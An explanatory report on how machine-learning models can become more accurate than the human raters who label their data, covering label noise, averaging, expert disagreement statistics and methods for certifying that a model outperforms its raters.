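# When AI models are more accurate than the people who label their data

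## How a model can become more accurate than its labelers

Many AI systems learn from judgements made by people. For example, a radiologist might record a tumour on a scan, or a mathematician might give a proof five marks out of seven. A judgement attached to an item in this way is a label, and the person who gives it, whether a specialist or a crowd worker, is a labeler or rater. Developers use some labels to train models and others to test them.

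Both practices usually treat the label as the truth. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) point out in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that this assumes the human is more accurate than any model that learned from human labels. When a model makes fewer mistakes than its raters, a disagreement between them is more often the rater's error than the model's. It is not obvious how a model can become more accurate than its raters, since it may have learned only from their answers, mistakes included.

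### Training, testing and two kinds of error

In supervised learning, the model assigns each item a probability for every possible label. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the rater's label, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the loss. After many passes over many items, the model can label items that no rater has seen. To test the model, the developer counts how often its answers match the labels on items held back from training.

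Chatbots need a further step because an open question has no single right wording to match. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The raters' preferences therefore reach the chatbot through the reward model, which also scores answers that no rater has read.

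Accuracy is how often labels match the truth, while agreement is how often two sets of labels match each other. Two radiologists who miss the same tumour agree, but both are wrong. Xu and colleagues criticize many benchmarks for confusing the two measures. Scoring a model against human labels measures agreement, so the model loses points when it is right and its raters are wrong. Measuring accuracy requires a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the truth, such as a biopsy.

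Random errors differ from rater to rater, or from one day to the next, and cancel out over many labels. Systematic errors don't cancel out, because most raters share them or they lean in one direction. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) used data from doctors who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same image again some time later repeated the earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. The changes in a doctor's own grades are random error, since the image was the same. Regrading doesn't reveal systematic errors, because a doctor who always mistakes a certain harmless spot for a lesion will do so on the second look too.

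### How averaging removes random error

Suppose five raters each decide whether a scan shows cancer, and each is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that among scans with the same true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. The majority is right whenever at least three raters are right. All five are right 33% of the time, exactly four 41% and exactly three 20%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. Mathematicians call results of this type jury theorems. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes them as showing that, in suitable circumstances, a larger group of voters outperforms a smaller group or a single person.

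A training set rarely has five labels for every item, so there is often no panel to poll. The model does the polling across similar items instead. Take a thousand scans with the same kind of shadow, all of them truly cancer, each read by one of these raters. About 800 carry the label "cancer" and about 200 do not. If nothing in the image separates the 200 from the 800, the loss is lowest when the model gives "cancer" a probability of 0.8 on every scan. Its most probable answer is then "cancer" every time, and it is right on all thousand where the raters were right on 800. (A model that memorised each scan together with its label would reproduce the 200 mistakes, so developers have to stop training short of that.)

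To test how much label error a model can overcome, Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard benchmark for which the true labels are available. With correct labels, the network misread 1.01% of new digits. They then gave each training label a 50% chance of being changed to one of the nine wrong digits, and the network's error rate rose only to 2.29%. With 80% of the training labels wrong, it was 8.23%. They corrupted the labels once, before training began, so each image kept the same label throughout and the network could average out the errors only across different images.

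A model can learn to recognize digits even when 80% of the labels are wrong, because the correct label is still the most common one. For images of a seven, 20% of the labels are "7", and the wrong labels are spread over the nine other digits at about 9% each. If 90% were wrong, every digit would be equally common and the model could learn nothing from the labels. The result holds, in the paper's words, "provided the teacher's errors are random".

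### Where most raters make the same mistake

By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when each rater is usually wrong. If most radiologists mistake an uncommon kind of tumour for scar tissue, and each of the five is right about it only 20% of the time, the majority will be right about 6% of the time. A model trained on their labels will give scar tissue a probability of 0.8 and choose that answer for every such tumour. More labels from similar raters will only make that estimate more precise. If the test labels also come from these raters, the mistake will raise the model's score.

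Raters can make the same error without sharing a false belief. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that votes are independent only if the truth is their latest common cause, and that in many expert panels it is not. When five radiologists read the same blurred scan, the latest common cause of their judgments is the scan rather than the patient's condition. If the blur hides a tumour, it hides it from all five, and a sixth opinion on the same scan adds little.

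### Clinicians and formulas

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book that compared clinicians with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would succeed on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the book drew on about 20 studies and that the formula did at least as well as the clinician in every one. Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but a flaw in its statistics made it a tie. Grove and Meehl later compared results from 136 studies. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the clinician was clearly ahead in 8, where "clearly" meant a gap on the order of 60% right against 50%. In most of the studies, the clinician had all the information the formula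 used and more.

This does not yet settle the puzzle about labels, because many of those formulas drew on records of what had happened in earlier cases. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used human judgments instead. Meehl had collected ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to that psychologist's ratings. He used the hospital diagnoses only afterwards, to compare the accuracy of the psychologists and the formulas.

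The formula was more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings it imitated in 86% of comparisons. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and compared the two on the rest, the formula was still more accurate 72% of the time. The margin was small, with a correlation with the diagnosis of .31 for the typical formula and .28 for the typical psychologist. The diagnosis was itself a clinical judgement, so it is a weaker reference standard than a biopsy.

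Goldberg explained the result as a trade. A formula applies the same weights on a Friday afternoon as on a Monday morning, so it drops the psychologist's inconsistency. It also drops anything sound in the psychologist's judgement that a weighted sum cannot express. He wrote the formula's net advantage as

G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ is how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ is how closely a weighted sum can predict the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and C is the correlation between what each leaves unexplained. In Goldberg's averages over all 861 patients, the gain from consistency is about .07 and the loss of subtler judgement is about .05. Allowing for rounding, the difference matches the net gain of .03 that he observed.

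Goldberg's data also allow a direct check on the averaging explanation. When he averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the average correlated .35 with the diagnosis, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to this average did slightly worse (.33). Averaging over people had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove. The remaining errors were those the psychologists shared. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who had warned that if judges share misconceptions about what a piece of information is worth, a model of the judges will weight it wrongly too.

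### Models that outplay the people they imitate

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies generative models, which produce text or moves by imitating human examples. It defines transcendence as a model scoring higher than every one of the experts it imitates. The paper first proves that plain imitation cannot achieve this if every expert contributes equally on every input. A perfect imitator's output is then the average of the experts' outputs, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

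The result depends on how the model picks its answer. A generative model normally draws at random from its probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely answer. When the temperature is close to zero, the model nearly always gives that answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess, where a move is in effect a player's label for a position. They trained models on games from the online server Lichess, leaving out all players above a chosen rating, and gave the models the moves and results but not the rules or the players' ratings. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 reached ratings of about 1500 when sampled at a temperature near zero. The improvement came mostly from a few positions in each game, which fits the idea that weak players play reasonably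 until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not become stronger than the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of that group, and they suggest that its players' errors are too similar to cancel out. Only one measurement supports this hypothesis, but it is what the averaging account would predict. They also note that their results show that a model can avoid its experts' errors, but give no evidence that it can find solutions that no expert could find.

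In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two routes that do not depend on a vote. They made up facts about a fictional world and created simulated experts who knew some of them and believed falsehoods about the rest, then trained language models on what the experts wrote. Voting worked as expected. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

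A model can also become more accurate than its labelers through selection. If experts write more about what they know than about what they don't, the right answer can dominate the data even though most people would get it wrong. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts. Assigning cases to raters at random prevents this effect, so people who commission labels may benefit from sending cases to the raters who know them.

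The remaining route is generalization, in which the model combines facts that no single expert knew all of. It worked much less well than the other routes. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that required this, compared with 20% for a crude guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. All of the experiments used an artificial world, so the results show that the routes exist but give little evidence of how much each contributes in a real system.

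### Three claims about labels that have "become noise"

People who say that expert labels have become noise may mean that the rater is less accurate than the model, that the rater's label adds no information beyond the model's answer, or that training on the label makes the model worse. The first claim does not imply either of the others.

For the information claim, suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and an expert on 80%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 cases, they agree on 740, and 720 of those shared answers are correct. They disagree on the other 260, where the model is right on 180 and the expert on 80. The accuracy claim holds, and in any single dispute the model is more likely to be right. But the expert's label still adds information, because the chance that the model is right rises from 90% to 97% when the two agree and falls to 69% when they disagree. The disputed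 cases include 80 of the model's 100 mistakes, so someone with time to check only about a quarter of the answers can find most of the mistakes by checking those cases. The label would add nothing only if the expert agreed with the model just as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. An expert who sees the model's answer first and mostly goes along with it might come close to that.

The digit experiment by Guan and colleagues is a counterexample to the claim that a model gets worse when it trains on labels less accurate than its own answers. The teacher was wrong half the time. The network began with random weights and ended with 2.29% error, so at some point it passed the teacher's 50% accuracy, and it kept improving as it trained on the same labels. However, the teacher's errors were random by design. If the teacher had always labeled sevens with a crossbar as ones, a network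 that already read them correctly would have learned to get them wrong. The network was also still learning the task from scratch. The experiment didn't test whether a capable finished model keeps its accuracy when it trains further on a weaker teacher's labels, as in weak-to-strong training.

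## Decide whether a label estimates a fact or constitutes the target

In most of the examples so far, the raters were estimating a fact. Whether a patient has cancer doesn't depend on what five radiologists write down. But raters also label comments as toxic, jokes as funny and one chatbot answer as better than another, and it is less obvious what would make one of those labels wrong. Anyone who claims that a model is more accurate than its raters first has to say what both are being measured against.

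A label estimates a fact when the right answer does not depend on what raters say. A label constitutes the target when raters' judgements settle, by definition, what the right answer is. To make such a definition exact, the person who commissions the labels has to choose whose judgements count, under what conditions those people judge, and how to combine the results. For an item x, the target is then

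T(x) = g(J₁(x), J₂(x), …, Jₙ(x))

Here J₁ to Jₙ are the judgements that the n members of the chosen group would give under those conditions, and g is the rule for combining them, such as a majority vote. If the group has one member, the target is that person's judgement, but if it has a million, one rater's label is a tiny part of the target. No such formula defines cancer, because the tumour would be there even if none of the radiologists had looked. Their judgements are evidence about it.

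### Three questions to ask about a label

A label estimates a fact if every rater could agree on it and still be wrong, as when five radiologists all miss the same tumour. It constitutes the target if the raters' agreement settles the question, as when the aim is to find jokes that amuse a particular audience and everyone in that audience is amused.

One test is whether later evidence could overturn the label. A biopsy can overturn a radiologist's reading. If the label comes from a survey of whether an audience found a joke funny, later evidence might show that some people misheard the joke or that the survey left out half the audience. It could not show that the people who heard it properly and laughed were mistaken about finding it funny.

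A label estimates a fact if replacing the raters would change only the guess, and constitutes the target if it would change the right answer. Better radiologists make better guesses about where a tumour is, but they don't change its location. Replacing an audience of teenagers with pensioners may change which jokes are funny, and neither audience has to be wrong.

Whether a label estimates a fact or constitutes the target depends on what the label is for, so two projects can use the same word for different targets. A talent agent who labels jokes "funny" to predict ticket sales is estimating a fact, because the sales can prove the label wrong.

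### Final rulings can still be wrong

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a game whose players appoint an official scorer and treat the scorer's rulings as final. Hart argued that the scorer's job is still to apply the game's scoring rule, so a scorer who misapplies it makes a mistake, even though nobody can reverse the ruling. He contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", which has no rule except what the scorer chooses to award, so the scorer cannot be wrong. According to *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, he accepted that judges have some discretion, but not enough to turn the law into that second game.

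The labels in a test set are often final, in that the developer scores every model against them and nobody reconsiders them, but they can still be wrong.

The American political philosopher John Rawls made a similar distinction between procedures. A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. Whether the defendant committed the crime is a fact independent of the trial, and no set of court rules will always lead to the right verdict. A lottery is an example of pure procedural justice, because nobody deserves to win before the draw and whoever wins a fair draw is the rightful winner. The result of a rigged draw has no authority, and neither does the result of a vote in which half the voters misread the question.

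Calling a baseball pitch involves both a fact and a convention. A pitch that the batter lets pass is a strike if it goes through an area over home plate called the strike zone, and otherwise a ball. Major League Baseball (MLB) used to treat the umpire's call as final. ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* (2026) reports that the league introduced an automated ball-strike (ABS) challenge system on opening day of the 2026 season. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and each team starts with two challenges and keeps the successful ones. According to MLB, twelve cameras track the pitch, which is a strike if any part of the ball touches any part of the zone.

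By about mid-June, Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026) counted 4,452 challenges, of which 2,373 (53.3%) overturned the umpire's call. Players challenge the calls they believe are wrong, so this percentage isn't the umpires' overall error rate. A mistaken call that nobody challenges still stands, as a mistaken ruling by Hart's scorer would.

The zone itself, by contrast, is the league's choice. Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard* lists it as 17 inches wide and extending from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, measured as the ball passes the middle of the plate. If the league had chosen the front of the plate, some sinking pitches that are now balls would be strikes. WBHM's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* reports that during minor league trials, officials lowered the zone after players said it was taller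 than they expected. The players' opinions mattered because the league was still deciding what a strike should be, and no camera measurement could have settled that. Once the league had decided, whether a given pitch touched the zone became a fact that an umpire or a badly calibrated camera could get wrong.

### Hard cases

Pathologists grade a tumour by comparing how its cells look under a microscope with criteria that the profession has agreed on. The grades are a convention, because the profession could have drawn the lines between them elsewhere. But a pathologist can still be wrong about whether a particular slide meets the criteria, and pathologists often disagree. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) cites an agreement score of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected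 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Doctors use the grade partly to predict how long the patient will live, which does not depend on anyone's criteria. Suppose a model rates a tumour as dangerous, a panel gives it a low grade, and patients with tumours like it tend to die early. The model predicts death better, but the panel may still be right about the grade. A developer who wants to predict death should therefore test the model against survival records, because testing it against grades would penalize it for using information that the criteria leave out. Marks on a proof also depend on chosen criteria, since a committee decides how many points each step is worth, and a grader can still misapply the scheme.

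The label "toxic" can have at least three targets. If a social media company wants to enforce its content policy, the target is whether a comment breaks the policy. If it wants to know whether comments drive people away, the target is how many people leave, which is a fact that no rater decides. If it wants to know whether readers find a comment offensive, the readers' judgements constitute the target, and the company has to choose which readers because groups can differ. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which non-Black raters were more likely than others to rate African American English as toxic. If the company wants to know how speakers of that dialect would take a comment, labels from another group estimate the wrong target.

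"Which answer is better?" usually combines a factual question with a matter of taste. One medical answer may be shorter and kinder while the other gives the correct dose. A rater can't be wrong about preferring the kinder tone, but one who chooses that answer because they believe its dose is correct has made a factual mistake. A single overall preference doesn't show which reason the rater had. Asking about accuracy and style separately lets researchers check the accuracy judgments against evidence and leave style to the raters.

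Mathematics allows a cleaner separation. A proof is valid or it isn't, and every referee can be wrong about it. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found an error in 1890. Whether a proof is elegant depends on what mathematicians value. If they all admire a proof today and their successors find it clumsy, the successors have different tastes, and no later discovery has to show that the earlier group was wrong. (An admirer who thought that an invalid proof was valid is another matter, since part of the admiration rested on a false belief.)

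The hardest case is when what people say they want differs from what they would want if they knew more. Suppose someone asks about a business plan and prefers the more encouraging of two answers, unaware that it leaves out a large tax bill. Their choice settles which answer they preferred at the time, but it is only an estimate if the aim is to give them the answer they would prefer knowing about the tax. One can test that estimate by telling them about the tax and asking again.

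This works for one missing fact, but nobody can inform a person of everything relevant and then observe the result. Whoever commissions the labels therefore has to say what the person is supposed to know. Without that limit, a developer could dismiss any choice a user makes as uninformed and replace it with the model's prediction, and the user couldn't prove the prediction wrong.

### One rater is only a sample

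Even when a group's judgement constitutes the target, a single member of the group can be a poor guide to it. Suppose that for each pair of answers, 60% of users prefer one answer and 40% the other, and that different users are in the minority each time. If the target is the majority's preference, a randomly chosen rater matches it 60% of the time. A model that has learned from many raters might match it every time. It would then predict the group's view more accurately than any single member, without having better taste than they do.

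A small panel does not help much when a group is divided 60/40. Five random raters match the group's majority 68% of the time and 25 raters 85%, and it takes about a hundred to reach 98%. Basile and colleagues suggest at least 12 raters for yes-or-no questions, so that a statistically significant majority can emerge. At the usual 5% level, 12 raters would have to split at least 10 to 2, and a group divided 60/40 would produce such a split in favour of the more popular answer only about 8% of the time.

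Testing against single raters hides the model's advantage over them. If users split 60/40 and each test label comes from one random user, a model that always predicts the majority choice will match only 60% of the labels. No model could score higher without knowing something about the particular rater behind each label, and two random users agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

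The choice of target also determines what the model should do with the other 40%. If the target is the whole distribution of views, the correct output is "60% prefer A", and a plain "A" leaves out the minority. If the target is what this particular user wants, a model that always gives the majority's answer will be wrong for 40% of users. Kucharski describes much the same choice in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, where a developer can aim for one named expert's judgement, a consensus, or the full spread of human responses.

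Kucharski's example is GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Five raters tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and no two chose the same set of tags. The published consensus kept only tags that at least two raters had chosen, which left "approval", though three of the five had not chosen it. When Kucharski compared individual raters with the consensus, most matched it poorly, and a language model trained on the consensus predicted it better than 87% of them did.

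The comparison is a little unfair to the raters, because they were asked what emotion they saw, not what others would say. The model's score was also modest (0.46 on a measure where 1 is perfect), and it did poorly on other emotion datasets until its developers trained it further on labels from those datasets. Kucharski concludes that, at best, the model learned the rule for combining the labels. The commenter's actual emotion is a separate fact, which all five raters could have got wrong.

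A model can thus be more accurate than every individual rater on a question of judgement, even though the group still decides what is correct. If users' tastes change next year, a model that still predicts this year's majority will be wrong, and the only way to find out will be to collect new labels.

### What to do with disagreement

Röttger and colleagues want dataset builders to choose between two approaches before labelling starts. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own beliefs, as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief set out in guidelines, such as a company's content policy. In this report's terms, descriptive labels help to constitute the target, while a prescriptive label estimates what the guidelines imply. Röttger and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, but they object to datasets built without a deliberate choice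 between them, because the labels then show neither a clear range of beliefs nor a consistent policy.

They tested the difference with 60 raters in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Raters who reported their personal feelings agreed with one another 73.9% of the time on average, and raters with detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but was given only a short definition. Its raters agreed 72.5% of the time, apparently because the short definition left them to rely on their own views.

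The 93.7% measures how consistently people applied the guidelines. It isn't evidence that the guidelines describe hate speech well, because a company with a very different policy might get equally high agreement on different labels. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that even detailed guidelines leave gaps that raters have to fill with their own judgement.

Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) leans further towards keeping differences between labels. She accepts that a single correct label makes sense for a question like "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" She calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation" and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views cannot all be right. A majority vote hides these differences, so she asks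 researchers to publish each rater's labels separately. This takes little extra work once the labels exist, and it lets later users of the dataset choose a different target.

Basile and colleagues divide their position, perspectivism, into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, researchers collect several opinions on each item and then reduce them to one label, while in the strong form they keep all the opinions when training and testing the model. Basile and colleagues apply the idea to medicine as well as language, and they place questions on a spectrum from subjective to objective according to how much raters agree.

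The amount of agreement is a poor test of whether a label estimates a fact or constitutes the target. Radiologists may disagree widely about a blurred scan even though a biopsy would settle the matter. Nearly everyone may agree that a certain slur is offensive, but its offensiveness still depends on how people take it. The low agreement on ovarian cancer slides could mean that the criteria are vague, the slides are hard to read or some pathologists need more training. Basile and colleagues mention ambiguity, difficulty and lack of skill among the causes of disagreement, and only ambiguity gives a reason to think that several answers are right. When a biopsy can check a diagnosis, a reading that misses a tumour is wrong, but keeping every reading may still help because the spread shows which cases are uncertain.

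Even a single rater can find two labels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy, which arises when the criteria allow several valid interpretations. They study how developers test "judges", language models that replace people in rating the answers of other AI systems. Most such tests make human raters pick a single option (a forced choice), so a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to drop one. Guerdan and colleagues instead ask for every option the rater considers reasonable, which they call the response set.

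Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 50 would accept either. If those 50 pick "no" nine times out of ten when they have to choose, "yes" gets 25 votes. A group in which 25 people accept only "yes" and 75 accept only "no" would give the same result, so the votes can't distinguish the two groups. Now suppose a model treats the same answers as reasonable, in the same proportions, but picks "yes" nine times out of ten when either is acceptable. It will answer "yes" 65% of the time. A developer who compares majorities will conclude that the model and the people disagree about the comment, when they differ only in which answer they pick when both are acceptable.

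Guerdan and colleagues write the general relation as

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of raters who would consistently endorse each response set if they were careful. E describes how often carelessness changes the set, F describes how people choose one option from it, and O is the distribution of forced choices that the developer sees. Even without careless errors, one can provably recover θ* from O only if the options cover every possible response set. A simple remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

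In tests on 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, judges chosen with the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also simulated a population of raters and found that decisions based on one rating per item differed from the whole population's decisions on 30% of items. Careless errors affected the choice of judge less than forced choices did, but they noticeably distorted estimates of how common toxic answers were. The simulation assumed that all raters were equally careless and that the judges were never careless, so careless errors may affect the choice of judge more in real projects.

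### Mistakes in matters of judgement

One objection is that this gives careless raters an excuse. Someone who misread the question or clicked the wrong button can say that the label was their judgement, and a company can defend a bad dataset in the same way. The excuse is hard to refute from the labels alone. Röttger and colleagues concede that a disagreement in descriptive annotation may reflect either a real difference in belief or an error. Basile and colleagues list separating the two as an open problem, including when it is possible at all.

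The three questions rule out the worst abuse, which is making labelers infallible by definition. A hospital cannot define the correct diagnosis as whatever its panel decides, because a biopsy could still prove the panel wrong. For real matters of judgement, the target is what people would say under stated conditions, such as having read both answers in full. A label from someone who read only the first line does not meet that condition. One way to look for such labels is to give raters the same item again later. If a rater's answer changes, either the rater has no settled view or one of the two labels does not match the rater's view.

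Asking the raters again won't reveal systematic errors, such as a shared belief that a made-up court case cited in an answer is real. But anyone can look up the case, tell the raters it doesn't exist and see whether they change their minds.

When raters follow written guidelines, their mistakes are easier to find if they say which rule they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that most projects lose this information, and proposes that raters record the relevant guidelines with every label. A reviewer can then see whether the rater chose the wrong rule, misapplied the right one or found a gap in the guidelines. An outsider can also use the record to object to the rule itself, which is a dispute about what the target should be rather than whether the label matches it.

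None of these checks will flag an attentive, well-informed rater who gives the same unusual answer every time. If the aim is to learn what people think, that rater has made no mistake, even if a model trained on everyone's labels never gives that answer.

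## Measure expert disagreement and what it says about accuracy

Often nobody has checked whether the labels are correct, and the only evidence of the raters' accuracy is how much they disagree. If two radiologists give opposite answers about the same scan, one of them is wrong, so disagreement limits how accurate raters can be on average. Agreement doesn't prove that they are accurate, because they may be making the same mistake.

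### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters' labels match, can be high simply because one label is common. If two radiologists each call one scan in ten "cancer" but pick those scans at random, they will agree 82% of the time, nearly always on "clear". A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

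Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The table shows three imaginary pairs of radiologists who read 100 scans each. Within each pair, both readers call the same number of scans cancer.

| Pair | Both say cancer | Only one says cancer | Both say clear | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
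|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 85 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| C | 36 | 28 | 36 | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |

Pairs A and B have the same raw agreement, but pair B's agreement is mostly on scans that both readers called clear. At least one reader in pair B called cancer on 15 scans, and both did on only five of those.

Real data show the same effect. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues, with an alpha of 0.37. They agreed only 72% of the time on gun control, but alpha was slightly higher at 0.41. Few texts in the commercial issues study had the positive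 label, and Nakamura and colleagues warn that when positive labels are rare, changing one label out of 100 can change alpha a great deal.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two equally accurate raters answer a yes-or-no question. Their errors are independent, and each rater is as likely to be wrong when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no". If each is right with probability a, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

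agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

so 72% agreement implies that each rater is right about 83% of the time. The equation has a second solution, 17%, because two raters who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. Agreement alone can't rule that out, so one has to assume that the raters do better than chance.

Kappa is no substitute for this calculation. Pairs B and C both have a kappa of 0.44, but on the same assumptions the readers in pair B are right 95% of the time and those in pair C 83%. (About half of pair B's cancer calls would still be false alarms, because so few of their patients have cancer.)

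The 83% depends on independent errors and on there being only two answers. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound that needs neither. They assume only that when one rater is right about an item, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. This is plausible when some items are easier than others. Two raters always agree when both are right, so if their accuracies are p₁ and p₂,

agreement ≥ P(both right) ≥ p₁ × p₂

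If two experts each have accuracy p, they agree at least p² of the time, so p is at most the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree on 72% of cases, each is at most about 85% accurate. This limit still holds when the experts share mistakes, but it is higher than necessary because shared mistakes increase agreement.

For a panel, Xu and colleagues take the square root of the mean agreement over all pairs of raters. This is a guaranteed upper limit on the raters' average accuracy only if they are equally accurate. For example, if one rater is always right and another is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, they agree on 50% of items. The square root is 71%, but their average accuracy is 75%. The paper's theorem avoids this problem by also counting each rater's agreement with themselves, which is always 100%. With three raters and 72% mean agreement between pairs, this raises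 the limit from 85% to 90%. The two limits converge as the panel grows.

The pairwise version can also fail for specialists, because they may violate the assumption about raters. If two doctors are each right only about their own half of the cases, they never agree on a yes-or-no question. The pairwise limit is then zero, although each doctor is right half the time. The strict limit is 71%, so it still holds.

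Xu and colleagues checked their assumption on images with known answers. They asked ten crowd workers to name the most common colour or shape in each of 100 images. For colours, a worker was right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another worker was right. For shapes, the figures were 54.2% and 58.6%. The assumption held in both tasks, though counting shapes is very different from diagnosing disease.

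### Certify that a model beats the average rater

A lower bound on the model's accuracy makes it possible to compare the model with the raters. Developers usually pool several raters' answers into one label, for example by majority vote, and measure how often the model matches it. Xu and colleagues prove that this score cannot exceed the model's accuracy if, on items where the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to give any particular wrong one.

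The model matches the pooled label no more often than it is right. When the pooled label is right, the model matches it only by being right too. When the pooled label is wrong, the model is, by assumption, no more likely to repeat the mistake than to be right.

If the lower bound for the model is above the upper bound for the raters, the model is more accurate than the average rater. Both bounds come from a limited number of items, so Xu and colleagues also calculate how confident one can be that the gap isn't due to chance. Call the raters' bound U, the model's bound L and the number of items N. Their simple method gives half the gap to the raters' bound and works out how much room this leaves for the model's:

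t₁ = (L − U) / 2

t₂ = L − √(U² + t₁)

confidence = 1 − exp(−2N × t₁²) − exp(−2N × t₂²)

Suppose the raters' mean pairwise agreement is 72%, so U is 0.849, and a model matches the pooled labels on 90% of 2,000 items. Then t₁ is 0.026, t₂ is 0.036, and the confidence is about 92%. With the same percentages but 500 items, the confidence would be only 22%.

These figures use the approximate bound for the raters, as Xu and colleagues do. With the strict bound and ten raters, confidence in the example drops to about 63%. With three raters, the strict limit is slightly above 90%, so the test is inconclusive. This isn't evidence against the model, because the bounds may be too loose to show its advantage.

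The choice of upper bound also affects the paper's main result. One of its datasets, SNLI, has 10,000 test items on which five raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A 2020 model, SemBERT, matched the pooled labels 91.9% of the time. The approximate upper bound for the raters was 87.9%, which gave 99.97% confidence that the model was better. The strict upper bound was 90.4%, which gives only about 58% confidence under the same formula.

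The paper also certified, with 47% confidence by the simple method, a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. If the raters' judgements determine whether a sentence counts as positive, that result instead suggests that the model predicts the panel's view better than the average panel member does. A model can do this without knowing any fact that the raters don't.

### When the model repeats the raters' mistakes

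The confidence figure covers only sampling error, not the chance that the assumptions are false. The assumption about the model is most likely to be false when the model learned from the same kind of rater who labelled the test.

Suppose a large panel reads 1,000 scans. Each rater is right 95% of the time on 800 ordinary scans, but the other 200 show an uncommon tumour that each rater recognizes only 30% of the time. The average rater is then right on 82% of all scans. The majority is right on nearly all the ordinary scans and wrong on nearly all the others, so a model that has learned to predict the majority is right on 80%, slightly less than the average rater. But the model matches the pooled labels every time, and the raters' mean agreement of 84% implies that their accuracy is at most 92%. The procedure would therefore certify the model as better with about 97% confidence.

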